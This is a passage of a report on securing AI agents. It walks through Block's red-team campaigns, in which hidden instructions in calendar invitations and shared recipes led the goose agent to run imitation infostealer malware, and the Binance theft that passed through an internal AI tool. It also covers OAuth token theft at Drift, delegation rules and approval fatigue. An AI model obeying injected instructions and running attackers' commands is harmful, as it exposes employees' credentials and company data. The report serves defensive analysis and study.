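Zero successes in roughly 250 invitations does not rule out a 1% success rate. At that rate, 250 invitations in a row would still fail about 8% of the time, and an attacker who sent one invitation to each of 10,000 employees would succeed about 100 times.

The second campaign used a "recipe", a package of instructions and settings that goose users can share. The testers held a fake video training session and showed attendees how to run a recipe that contained hidden instructions. Several requests reached the testers' server, but a typo in the instructions kept the program itself from running.

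For the third, the testers contacted goose's developers through public channels to report a fake bug in recipes. While investigating, an employee ran the testers' recipe, which started the imitation infostealer on the employee's laptop. Block's monitoring detected unusual behaviour shortly afterwards. The response team isolated the affected environment and, with the testers' help, traced what had happened. Block doesn't say how many minutes this took, and a real infostealer needs very few.

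Block then changed its calendar settings so that invitations from unknown outsiders don't appear on an employee's main calendar until the employee acknowledges them. Its developers made goose display a recipe's instructions when someone loads the recipe, and remove the kind of hidden text the testers had used. They also added an early detector for prompt injection, and the security team improved its monitoring.

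These changes make it harder for hostile text to reach goose, or easier to notice when it has, but none of them reduces what goose can do on a laptop. Block goes further in its general advice, telling companies to check authorisation outside the AI system. In an interview about the test, its security chief, James Nettesheim, said he wants agents to run with least privilege, as he wants his software engineers to do. Briefly's *Block red-teamed its own AI agent to run an infostealer* includes that excerpt, and Conffab's *Block red-teamed its own AI agent to run an infostealer* (2026) quoted another in mid-January 2026.

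### Prompt injection as a permissions problem

The laptop ran the testers' program because the commands came from goose, which was acting for an employee who was allowed to run commands. This made goose a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Recipes made the problem worse because goose added their text to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model is trained to give more weight than the material it reads.

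A company can reduce the chance that an injection works or the damage it does. Better models lower the chance, and Block's testers found recent ones so hard to divert that the testers needed very long instructions. The damage depends on the agent's permissions. If a sales trainee's agent and a payroll manager's agent both follow the same hidden sentence, the trainee's might leak a list of prospects, while the manager's could redirect salaries. The attacker needs no extra skill to cause the greater damage, because only the recipient differs.

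An agent running on a laptop can access whatever is stored there. If an infostealer copies a token, the thief can use it from another computer without the agent. Narrowing the agent's permissions therefore achieves little if the agent can still read files that contain the employee's credentials.

Block concludes, probably correctly, that no single control would have prevented the attack, but a disposable virtual machine could have made it much less useful. This is a simulated computer that holds no credentials and that the employee deletes afterwards. If goose had run the recipe on one, the infostealer would have found little to steal. The drawback is inconvenience, since programmers often want an agent because it can work with their real files and accounts.

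### The rule of two on an ordinary sales day

The rule of two, which Meta published for AI agents in October 2025, tries to limit the damage without relying on the model to recognise hostile text. In a single session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it reads input that an outsider could have written;
- it has access to sensitive data or systems;
- it can change something or send information out.

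A session is a stretch of work during which the agent keeps the same text in view. If a task needs all three properties, the agent must start a fresh session or have a person supervise it, for example by approving the action. The reasoning is that an outsider needs a way in, data worth stealing and a way out, so removing any one of them prevents the theft.

The following day is invented. Marsh, a sales employee, has an agent connected to email, a calendar, the web and the company's customer records.

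| Task | Outsiders' text | Sensitive data | Sends or changes something | Allowed unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise overnight emails from customers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research a possible customer on the web | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Add Marsh's dictated notes on a call to a customer's record | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send a public brochure to ten addresses Marsh types in | No | No | Yes | Yes |
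| Answer a customer who emails to ask for a discount | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Move a meeting after a customer emails new times | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turn website enquiries into customer records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule blocks the three tasks that a customer starts and the agent finishes, which are probably the ones Marsh most wants to hand over. The other four are useful, but Marsh still has to do most of the replying.

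Even this table overstates what the agent can do, because it assumes that Marsh starts a new session for each task. If Marsh keeps one session open all day, the emails from the first task stay in the agent's context, and it can no longer update the customer's record or even send the brochure. The table also assumes that the record used in the third task contains no outsiders' text. Sales staff often paste customers' emails into records, so a strict reading would block that task too.

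Splitting a task between sessions can recover some of the lost work. For the discount request, one session could read the customer's email and fill in a form with a customer number, a product code and a quantity. A second session, which never sees the email, would look up the permitted discount and send a quote to the address already on file. An injected instruction could still change the quantity from 10 to 10,000, but it couldn't get the agent to send the customer list to a stranger. This only works if the form has no room for free text, because a written summary can carry the hostile instruction into the second session. Notes that the agent keeps from one session to the next can carry it too.

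The rule would have required supervision before goose ran a command in Block's first campaign, since goose was reading outsiders' invitations on a laptop full of sensitive data. It might not have required it in the third campaign, because a company might well count a recipe as trusted input when the employee chose to open it.

The rule also doesn't account for how much harm an action can do. Moving a meeting and paying £10,000 both count as changing something. Two properties can also be enough to cause damage. An agent that reads web pages and can delete the company's public brochures complies with the rule, but a hidden instruction could get it to delete them all. Some newer designs penalise risky combinations instead of forbidding them. The rule of two is still a good default for agents that nobody has examined closely, because a security team can apply it from a list of connected tools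 without predicting what the agent will do.

### How the thieves reached Binance's wallets

Binance first described the theft on 30 October 2026, in a *Security Incident Update* that attributed it to an engineer's compromised laptop and didn't mention AI. It mentioned the AI tool in a longer report on 3 November, which *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes at length. Binance calls the three engineers involved A, B and C. A and C worked on wallets, the systems that hold and send cryptocurrency.

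| Time (UTC on 29 October) | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Engineer A installs a tool that the attackers have tampered with. Binance replaces the computer and A's credentials, but the attackers have learned who works on the wallets. |
| September | Engineer B, who is looking for a new job, runs an "assignment" from a fake interview on a work computer. Binance's security software misses the malware. |
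| 20 October | The attackers use B's computer and an internal AI tool to compromise the computers of A and C. On A's they find a token for deploying software. |
| 29 October, 17:15–19:56 | They log on to C's computer, use A's stolen credentials to deploy a program, and start the attack. |
| 20:05–20:09 | Five wallets send the attackers 233 million units of the currency XRP. Other currencies follow. |
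| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer takes place. |

The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance promised to cover customers' losses, and about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen by the time of the report, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). (The $8 billion is in Singapore dollars.)

AsiaOne also cites a person familiar with the hack who said that only a limited number of engineers had direct access to wallets, as least privilege requires. But the attackers reached two of those engineers through B, whom Binance doesn't describe as part of the wallet team. The number of people with direct access therefore understated the danger, because B's computer and the AI tool together gave the attackers a route to the same wallets.

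Requiring a second person to approve new wallet software might have stopped the attack, but only if that person wasn't C. The attackers controlled both A's and C's computers, so they could perhaps have submitted the change as one and approved it as the other. An approver outside the team, using a separate device, would have been much harder to impersonate.

Slow revocation seems to have been very expensive. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that the first transactions came to almost $400 million, only about 6% of the total. After Binance received an alert about them and began to investigate, $1.4 billion in bitcoin left. Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations while the theft continued. Rehearsing those procedures beforehand might have saved more money than any improvement to the AI tool, though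 it's impossible to tell how much.

### What the AI tool could reach

Binance hasn't named the tool or disclosed which account the tool used or what it could do on other people's computers. *币安63亿美元被盗案内幕* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that press reports don't explain the mechanism either. Binance is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them, according to *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı.

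Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, which suggests that they altered the tool. But it also describes them as accessing the tool through B's computer, which could mean that they simply used it as B would have. Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls. That may mean the access controls were part of the problem, but companies often rebuild everything an attacker has touched.

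The right remedy depends on how the attack worked. If B was allowed to run commands on colleagues' computers through the tool, the attackers only needed B's login, and Binance should have narrowed B's permissions. If the tool's own account could reach computers that B couldn't, the tool was a confused deputy and should have checked whose request it was carrying out. The attackers might have planted instructions in something that A's and C's copies of the tool would read, which would be prompt injection. Or they might have changed the tool's code so that colleagues who opened it ran malware, as can happen with any shared software.

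The rule of two would have been hard to apply to the first two possibilities. It restricts agents that read outsiders' text, but a request from a colleague's account looks like an insider's. After September, an outsider controlled that colleague's computer. A company that relies on the rule therefore also has to limit what a trusted colleague can ask a shared tool to do.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps as a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission to deploy software, none of which, he says, required a model. His company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his argument does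 little to promote it.

As Segal says, attackers managed all these steps before language models existed, but these attackers could still have used AI to write the malware or the recruiter's messages. Even the step on 20 October may not have needed AI. Attackers have long moved between computers with the ordinary software that companies use to manage them, and Binance's AI tool may have served the same purpose. It's also unclear whether the deployment permission was "over-broad". Engineer A presumably needed to deploy wallet software, so the fault may have been that A could do it alone and with a token stored on a laptop.

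Segal points out that an employee who runs a malicious file during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to the interview. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. But several weeks passed between the fake interview and 20 October, and an early report would have let the company cut off B's computer and B's access to the AI tool. He suggests promising in advance not to punish employees who report such mistakes, which has almost no downside. The same promise would help when an employee connects an agent against company policy and then sees it do something strange.

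### What a test and a theft can each establish

Block's test is much better evidence than the Binance theft about how an attack on an agent works, because the testers knew what they had sent and published their failures, including the embarrassing ones. Real attackers don't publish their failures, so a collection of thefts will make attacks look more reliable than they are. The test also proves that an outsider's text could get goose to run a program on an employee's laptop, at least in the version Block used then.

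Block's test doesn't measure how much harm a real attack would cause, because the testers used imitation malware and the response team stepped in. The testers also had information an outsider would lack. They knew which goose extensions their colleagues used, and Block's own threat researchers told them which malware to copy. Criminals could make up for that with more time and more attempts. Binance's attackers were more patient than Block's testers, beginning in June and taking the money in late October.

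The theft shows that determined attackers will use a company's internal AI tool if they come across it, and that such an attack can lead to a real loss. It can't show how much of that loss to attribute to the tool, which would be almost none if the attackers could have reached A and C by other means. Binance also has an interest in describing the campaign as sophisticated, because people are more likely to forgive a company for falling to a sophisticated attack. It has hired an outside firm to check its findings, and that review could resolve much of the uncertainty by stating which account the tool used and whether A and C had to do anything for the attack to work.

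In both cases, an employee first had to run something from a stranger. The developer at Block might just as easily have run an ordinary script that came with a convincing bug report, so the compromise can't be attributed entirely to goose. The recipe helped disguise the attack because it looked like a set of instructions rather than a program.

Companies could learn more by starting a test with the access Binance's attackers had on 20 October. They would give testers control of one ordinary employee's account, so the testers would not need to trick anyone. The testers would list every system and colleague's computer they could reach through the company's agents, then repeat the exercise with the agents switched off. The difference between the two lists would be the access that the agents add. Neither Block nor Binance has published that information.

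## The Drift token theft and tokens that name both employee and agent

At Binance, the attackers found a software deployment token on one engineer's computer. In August 2025, another group stole tokens from Salesloft, which gave them access to many of its customers at once. Salesloft supplies Drift, an AI chat agent that answers visitors on companies' websites and looks for sales leads among them.

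Companies that use Drift can connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The connection uses OAuth, the usual method for giving a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. Someone at the company logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection, and Drift then holds a token that gives it access to the company's records.

### What the stolen tokens opened

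*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by investigators for Google, dates the thefts from Salesforce to 8–18 August. In one example, the thieves counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases before exporting data in bulk. They then searched the data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data. They deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived.

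Drift's effective authority therefore went well beyond sales leads. If someone had pasted a cloud key into a support case, anyone with a token that gave access to the case could use the key to reach everything it opened. An access review would have shown only a permission to read cases. Mandiant hadn't seen the thieves use any of the credentials by late August, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*.

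Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce said a "small number of customers" were affected. Both could be true, because Google counted organisations that might have lost data, and 700 may well be a small share of Salesforce's customers. Google's statement is more useful because Salesforce didn't give a number.

The theft also affected services other than Salesforce. At first Salesloft believed that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google announced that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

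### Why the tokens worked for the thieves

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page of security notices, the intruders were in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, long before the thefts. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruders entered the GitHub account or why it kept the tokens in the cloud environment.

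The tokens evidently worked as bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. Salesforce received valid tokens for a connection its customers had approved. The thieves' requests came from unusual places, including rented servers and the anonymising network Tor, but Drift's own traffic comes from a published list of addresses. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses would probably have blocked them.

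Drift also needed standing access, since it had to work while the person who had connected it was away. OAuth provides this through two kinds of token. An access token opens the service, usually for a short time, and a refresh token lets the program obtain new access tokens without another login. A thief who has the refresh token and any secret the program uses to identify itself can obtain new access tokens too, so their short life offers little protection. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds of token on 20 August, and Google said the attacks then stopped.

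The tokens would have been just as useful to the thieves if they had belonged to ordinary scheduling software, and Google's investigators don't describe anyone tricking Drift's language model. But agents need tokens to work, and an agent's supplier may hold them for hundreds of companies. Tyler McLellan, one of the investigators, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had enabled access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. A customer could limit what its own connection allowed, but it couldn't control how Salesloft guarded the token.

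### Token exchange, step by step

A company can make its agents request a narrow, short-lived token for each service instead of giving them lasting, general ones. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program trades one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, approved the specification.

Suppose Reyes, a buyer in a procurement department, wants an agent to pay a supplier.

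1. Reyes logs in, and the company's login service issues a token that identifies Reyes. This is the "subject token". It can include a field called `may_act`, which identifies the agent that may act for Reyes.
2. The agent obtains a token that identifies the agent itself, the "actor token".
3. The agent sends both tokens to the login service. It also states where it wants to use the new token (the audience) and what it wants to do there (the scope).
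4. The login service checks both tokens, confirms that this agent may act for Reyes, and applies the company's policy. It can refuse the request or allow less than the agent asked for.
5. If it agrees, it issues a new token. The `sub` field names Reyes, `act` names the agent, `aud` names the payment service and `exp` sets the expiry time.
6. The payment service checks the token before it pays, and can record both names in its log.

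One of the specification's examples has a token that lasts 60 seconds, so if somebody copies it from a log file an hour later, it will have expired. The audience limit also makes the token useless at other services, provided they check that field.

The actor token is optional. Without it, the login service can issue only an impersonation token, which names only Reyes, so the payment service can't distinguish the agent from Reyes. Impersonation in Jones and colleagues' sense is milder than an agent working in Reyes's open browser session, because the token can still have a narrow scope and a short life.

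A token request that lists several scopes and several audiences asks for every scope at every audience, which a developer may not expect. Suppose an agent needs to read from an invoice archive and write to the payment service. If it requests "read" and "write" for both services in one token, it also asks for permission to alter the archive and read from the payment service. Making a separate request for each service avoids this.

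### What would have helped against the Drift thieves

Naming both the customer's employee and Drift in each token wouldn't have stopped the theft. A stolen token would still have worked from the thieves' servers, and their requests would have been logged as Drift's.

Short token lifetimes would have helped more, but only if the thieves couldn't obtain new tokens. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, also recommend tying an agent's credentials to a private key. The agent signs each request with the key, so a copied token doesn't work without it. They add that the language model must never have access to credentials, since a prompt injection could make it disclose them.

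The Drift thieves were inside the supplier's cloud environment, however, and might have copied the keys along with the tokens. Special hardware can make a key very hard to copy. Kasselman and colleagues mention this but don't require it. An intruder who controls the agent's computer could still use that hardware to sign requests, but only while the intrusion lasts.

### The intersection rule in a procurement example

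Employees and agents shouldn't be able to pass on authority they lack. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, accordingly require each delegation in a chain to narrow the scope, and Surapani and colleagues want every action to stay within what a person actually delegated. These requirements lead to a rule for what an agent's effective authority should be:

$$E = R \cap G_1 \cap G_2 \cap \dots \cap G_n \cap T$$

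R is the set of things the employee may do now, each G is a grant in the chain, and T is the task's scope. The symbol ∩ means keeping only what appears in every set. For spending limits, the lowest applies, and for expiry times, the earliest.

Suppose Reyes asks a purchasing agent to buy office chairs. The agent compares quotes, places an order with a supplier called Harrow, and passes the bill to an invoice agent. The invoice agent checks the bill against the order and pays £1,840 through the payment service. The company has already worked out the task's scope, which is itself a hard problem.

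| Permission in the payment service | Reyes | After the grant to the purchasing agent | After the grant to the invoice agent | After applying the task's scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | All | Furniture suppliers' only | Furniture suppliers' only | Invoice 2207 only |
| Pay invoices | Up to £10,000 each | Up to £5,000 each | Up to £2,000 each | £1,840 to Harrow, once |
| Export payment history | Yes | Yes, to compare prices | No | No |
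| Change bank details | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expiry | None | 6 pm | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the purchasing agent mistakenly granted the invoice agent payments of up to £8,000, the invoice agent still couldn't pay more than £5,000. If Reyes's manager cut Reyes's own limit to £1,000 while the agents were working, the payment to Harrow should fail even though both grants allow it.

A token alone can't produce that last result. Ibrahim and Li point out that a token's contents stay fixed once the login service issues it, and that its scope limits the program without defining what the employee may do. The payment service therefore has to look up Reyes's current limit when the request arrives.

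The token that the invoice agent presents might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "reyes",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:create",
  "exp": 1796120700,
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent that passed it the job. Jones and colleagues allow the payment service to consider only the main fields and the current agent when making its decision. The purchasing agent's name is included only as a record.

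The inner field also contains only an identity, so it doesn't show that the purchasing agent had a limit of £5,000. The login service must therefore apply the rule at each exchange, before it issues the new token. The specification allows the service to narrow the scope but doesn't require it to. If the service grants whatever the invoice agent requests, the token will show a complete chain of names but still carry too much authority.

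Specifications also differ on where to put the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues keep the employee in `sub` but identify the agent in the `client_id` field. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent these relationships across token types. A company that collects logs from 20 services may have to search several fields to find everything one agent did.

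### Services with coarse scopes

The scope in Reyes's token is `payments:create`, which isn't limited to £1,840 or to Harrow. If the payment service doesn't support a narrower scope, the rule still gives the right answer, but the service can't enforce it. Unless the service also checks Reyes's own limit, the invoice agent could pay any amount.

Kasselman and colleagues suggest transaction tokens for requests that pass through several programs inside a service. Such a token can carry the amount of a payment, so nobody who gets hold of it can reuse it for another payment or change £1,840 to £18,400. But the payment service's developers have to build support for these tokens, and the amount has to be right when the token is issued.

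A company can put a gateway between the agent and an older service. The gateway holds the service's credentials and checks the supplier and amount before it forwards each request. This works with coarse scopes, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the service.

Even a fine-grained scope may not limit the total an agent can spend. With a ceiling of £2,000 per payment and a token that lasts ten minutes, an agent that makes one payment a second could spend £1.2 million. To enforce "once" in the table's last column, the payment service has to record each token's use, because paying an invoice doesn't change the token. Surapani and colleagues count limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in the field.

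Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents, which does track an agent's history and budget. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents sharing a £2,000 budget might check it at the same moment, both find enough money, and each spend the full amount.

### Agents that several employees share

The rule starts with one employee's rights, so it's unclear which rights it should use when an agent serves a whole team. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, concludes that no popular protocol supports such agents.

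Suppose Reyes shares a chat channel and an agent with Lund, a trainee who may read invoices but not pay them. If the agent has every permission that either of them has, Lund can use it as a confused deputy to pay invoices. If it has only the permissions they share, it can't pay anyone, and a newcomer with no permissions would disable it for everyone.

It's better to use the rights of whoever made the request, with a separate token for each request. That stops Lund from ordering a payment, but it doesn't protect information the agent already has. If the agent read a confidential quote for Reyes in the morning, the quote may still be in its notes when Lund asks a question in the afternoon. The agent can answer without calling the payment service again, so no permission check takes place. The company would need to keep separate notes for each employee, which removes some of the benefit of sharing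 an agent.

Revocation is also awkward when employees share an agent. Withdrawing Reyes's grant to the invoice agent shouldn't stop payments that a colleague has delegated to it. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that treats delegations as a graph and keeps an agent available as long as one independent route to it remains valid. Once Reyes's grant is withdrawn, the agent should act only within the colleague's grant.

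### Work that continues after the employee logs off

Employees will often want an agent to finish a job overnight, and logging off doesn't mean they have withdrawn their permission. But a 60-second token can't support an eight-hour job, and a thief who steals a token that lasts all night can use it until morning.

Jones and colleagues expect that a login service usually won't issue a refresh token when one temporary credential is exchanged for another, but they allow one when the employee is absent. This lets the agent keep its access while the employee is away, but it also brings back some of the risk at Drift. The exchange also doesn't closely link the old and new tokens, so the new token doesn't automatically end when Reyes's session does.

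It would be safer for the login service to record the grant itself, for example "match and pay furniture invoices until Friday". The agent's credential would identify the agent but wouldn't authorise payments. Before each payment, the agent would request a new short-lived token, and the login service would check whether the grant still stood and what Reyes was currently allowed to do. If Reyes left the company, the agent's next request would fail because Reyes would no longer have any rights.

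Zhou and Zhang note that a second agent may continue after the first has changed its plan. Suppose Reyes cancels the chairs at 5 pm. The purchasing agent drops the order, but the invoice agent has already queued the payment and still holds a valid token. They also mention retries. If the payment service pays Harrow but its confirmation gets lost, the invoice agent may pay again, and both payments will pass every permission check. The payment service can prevent this by refusing to pay the same invoice twice, no matter who makes the request.

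### Tools that use their own credentials

An agent often reaches the payment service through an intermediate program called a tool. South points out that MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, hasn't fully standardised how a tool logs in to the service behind it, so developers often build their own method.

A developer in a hurry may give the tool one administrator key for the payment service. Reyes's token then gives the agent access to the tool, but the tool sends the payment service the administrator key, which doesn't identify Reyes or either agent and doesn't include the £2,000 limit. The payment service can check only the tool's authority, so the narrower permissions set earlier in the chain have no effect unless the tool enforces them.

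Forwarding the agent's own token would preserve the names, but Kasselman and colleagues advise against it because it gives more programs a usable credential. They prefer that the tool exchange the token it received for a new one that works only at the payment service. They also advise against permanent API keys, which are strings of characters that identify a program to a service. These keys don't show who is acting and are hard to replace.

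Microsoft tells companies to have each service check the identity, role and scope on every call instead of trusting the coordinating agent. It says teams often can't say clearly whether an agent acts under its own identity, the user's delegated authority or a mix of both. A quick way to find out is to have a colleague with few permissions ask the agent for something it should refuse, then check the name in the payment service's log.

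Agents that work through a browser are harder to fit into this scheme because, as South notes, clicking buttons on a screen bypasses the authorisation controls that companies apply to direct connections between programs.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its tokens

Stopping an agent leaves its tokens valid, so anyone with a copy can keep using them. Revoking a token doesn't stop the agent, which may still have other tokens, files it has already downloaded, or a second agent working for it.

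The Drift thieves exported data with their own software, so switching off Drift on 8 August would not have interrupted exports that used valid tokens they already had. Revoking the tokens on 20 August did interrupt the exports, even though Drift stayed online until 5 September.

As soon as Salesloft had revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce, it asked customers to reconnect. But it hired Mandiant only in late August, and Mandiant's timeline for the intrusion runs to 5 September, so customers who reconnected promptly were giving new tokens to a system that the intruders might still have been able to enter. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that Salesforce disabled the Drift connection on 27 August and all other Salesloft connections a day later.

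Salesloft also replaced the credentials that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once. It couldn't do the same for customers who had connected Drift with API keys, and told them to revoke those keys at each service themselves. A company that wants to cut off an agent quickly should know beforehand which of its connections use API keys.

How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. The service can read a self-contained token and verify the login service's signature without contacting the login service. This is fast, but a revoked token may keep working until it expires. Alternatively, the service can check the token with the login service on every request, which is called introspection. The service then rejects a revoked token at the next request, but each check adds a delay and fails if the login service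 is down.

Suppose an agent is deleting a database every 35 seconds, Muneeb Akhter's rate at Opexus. If the company revokes the agent's access when its self-contained token has an hour left, the agent could delete about 100 more databases, compared with one or two if the token has a minute left.

A service can also subscribe to alerts about revoked sessions and disabled accounts. Kasselman and colleagues make the subscription optional, but a service that receives such an alert must stop using any cached tokens and decisions that are no longer valid. Relying on alerts avoids an extra check for every payment, but it only works if the alerts arrive.

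Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation to decide whether revoking one token should also revoke the tokens obtained with it. Revoking Reyes's token may therefore leave the purchasing agent's and invoice agent's tokens working. The login service can cancel all three if it has recorded which token was obtained with which.

Microsoft recommends having a shutdown procedure that invalidates an agent's credentials and tokens, and practicing it regularly. It also warns that revocation is slow and incomplete when several agents share a secret. If ten agents use the same key, the company can't cut off one without replacing the key for the other nine, and it may hesitate to do that during an incident.

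The procurement team could practice revoking the invoice agent's access in the middle of a harmless test payment. They would stop the program, try its old token from another computer, check whether the agent can obtain a new one, and look for queued payments. The time until the last request fails measures the company's control better than the time until the agent's window closes.

### Which standards exist in late 2026

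Token exchange has been an approved standard since January 2020. The IETF has reviewed and published it, although its formal rank is "Proposed Standard". Most of the additions for agents, or for work across several companies, are still drafts. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF. When a working group adopts a draft, it agrees to develop the text further but does not approve it.

By September 2026, a group working on identities for software had adopted the agent guidance by Kasselman and colleagues as a working-group draft under a new name. API Evangelist, a site that follows standards for connecting software, reported that nothing from this group had yet become a published standard. IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page listed several other documents as working-group drafts in mid-2026. McGuinness's proposal for naming agents consistently is an individual draft, as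 is *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), which combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents.

| Specification | What it would let a company do | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Trade tokens and name both employee and agent | Standard, January 2020 |
| Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0 | Alert services when a session or account changes | Final OpenID specification |
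| Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains | Carry an employee's identity and authority to another organisation's service | Working-group draft, in last call from April 2026 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Use the company's login provider to get tokens for outside services | Working-group draft, May 2026 |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Combine existing standards for agents | Working-group draft, September 2026 |
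| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | Name agents the same way in different types of token | Individual draft, April 2026 |
| AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework | Link user consent to a chain of agents | Individual draft, July 2026 |

The two cross-company drafts deal with much the same problem. On 27 April, the IETF opened its last call, the final round of comments before a decision, on the more general draft. The other, which the IETF announcement also calls Cross-App Access, relies on a login provider that the outside service already trusts. If Reyes's company and a travel site both accept logins from the same provider, the agent can get a token for the travel site without Reyes approving a separate connection there. This also gives the company one place to refuse access.

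A company doesn't have to wait for all of this. South judges that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses internal tools under one login service while the employee waits for the result. That covers Reyes's first agent if the payment service belongs to the same company. The methods are weaker for overnight work, outside services and the handover to a second agent. MCP doesn't solve the handover problem. Ibrahim and Li find that the newer version of OAuth it requires handles delegation and scopes no differently from the old one.

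## Asking employees to approve each action

Narrow permissions will eventually stop an agent in the middle of a job, and many products then ask the employee whether the agent may continue. Coding agents, which write and run software for programmers, have the longest record of such requests.

### What a prompt shows

Anthropic's Claude Code could originally read a project's files freely but needed permission to edit them or run commands, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). The permission prompt shows the command, and the user can allow it once, tell the program not to ask again, or refuse.

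Employees often can't judge a command by its text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which clears out old build files and compiles a program again. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. The approval prompt would look the same in both of the paper's example projects, but in one the command deletes only the build files, and in the other it also deletes the source code and its entire history. Office tools have a similar problem. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that a permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail.

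Many users don't read the whole approval prompt. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true level of care is probably lower.

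### Where the 93% figure comes from

Papers on agent security often repeat that users approve 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which doesn't give the number of users, the period covered or a breakdown by type of action. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97%, again without those details.

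A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve requests without reading them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads them would approve 100%. Real users refuse more often than either, presumably because they also turn down harmless requests when they change their minds or prefer another method. The approval rate would be informative only if Anthropic also knew how many requests should have been refused.

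Anthropic contrasts the 3% of requests that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject when Claude Code proposes how to do a whole task. The difference suggests that people push back when they can judge what they are shown. But a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users who have approved a plan have good reason to approve its steps.

The settings users choose are better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many similar requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of its command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. The rules stay in place after the task ends, so prompts meant to keep the agent's permissions narrow have led many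 users to give it broad standing access.

### Experiments with requests that people should refuse

To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them it was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

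Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells the automatic alternative to approval prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and programmers might take more care with their employer's live database. The decline from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue, since people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even so, a company would need a strong reason to believe that its own staff catch most dangerous commands.

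*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. The assistant asked one group to approve every action. In the second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten for the participant to decide. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

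| Who decided | Participants | Average number of prompts | Extra actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model, then the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

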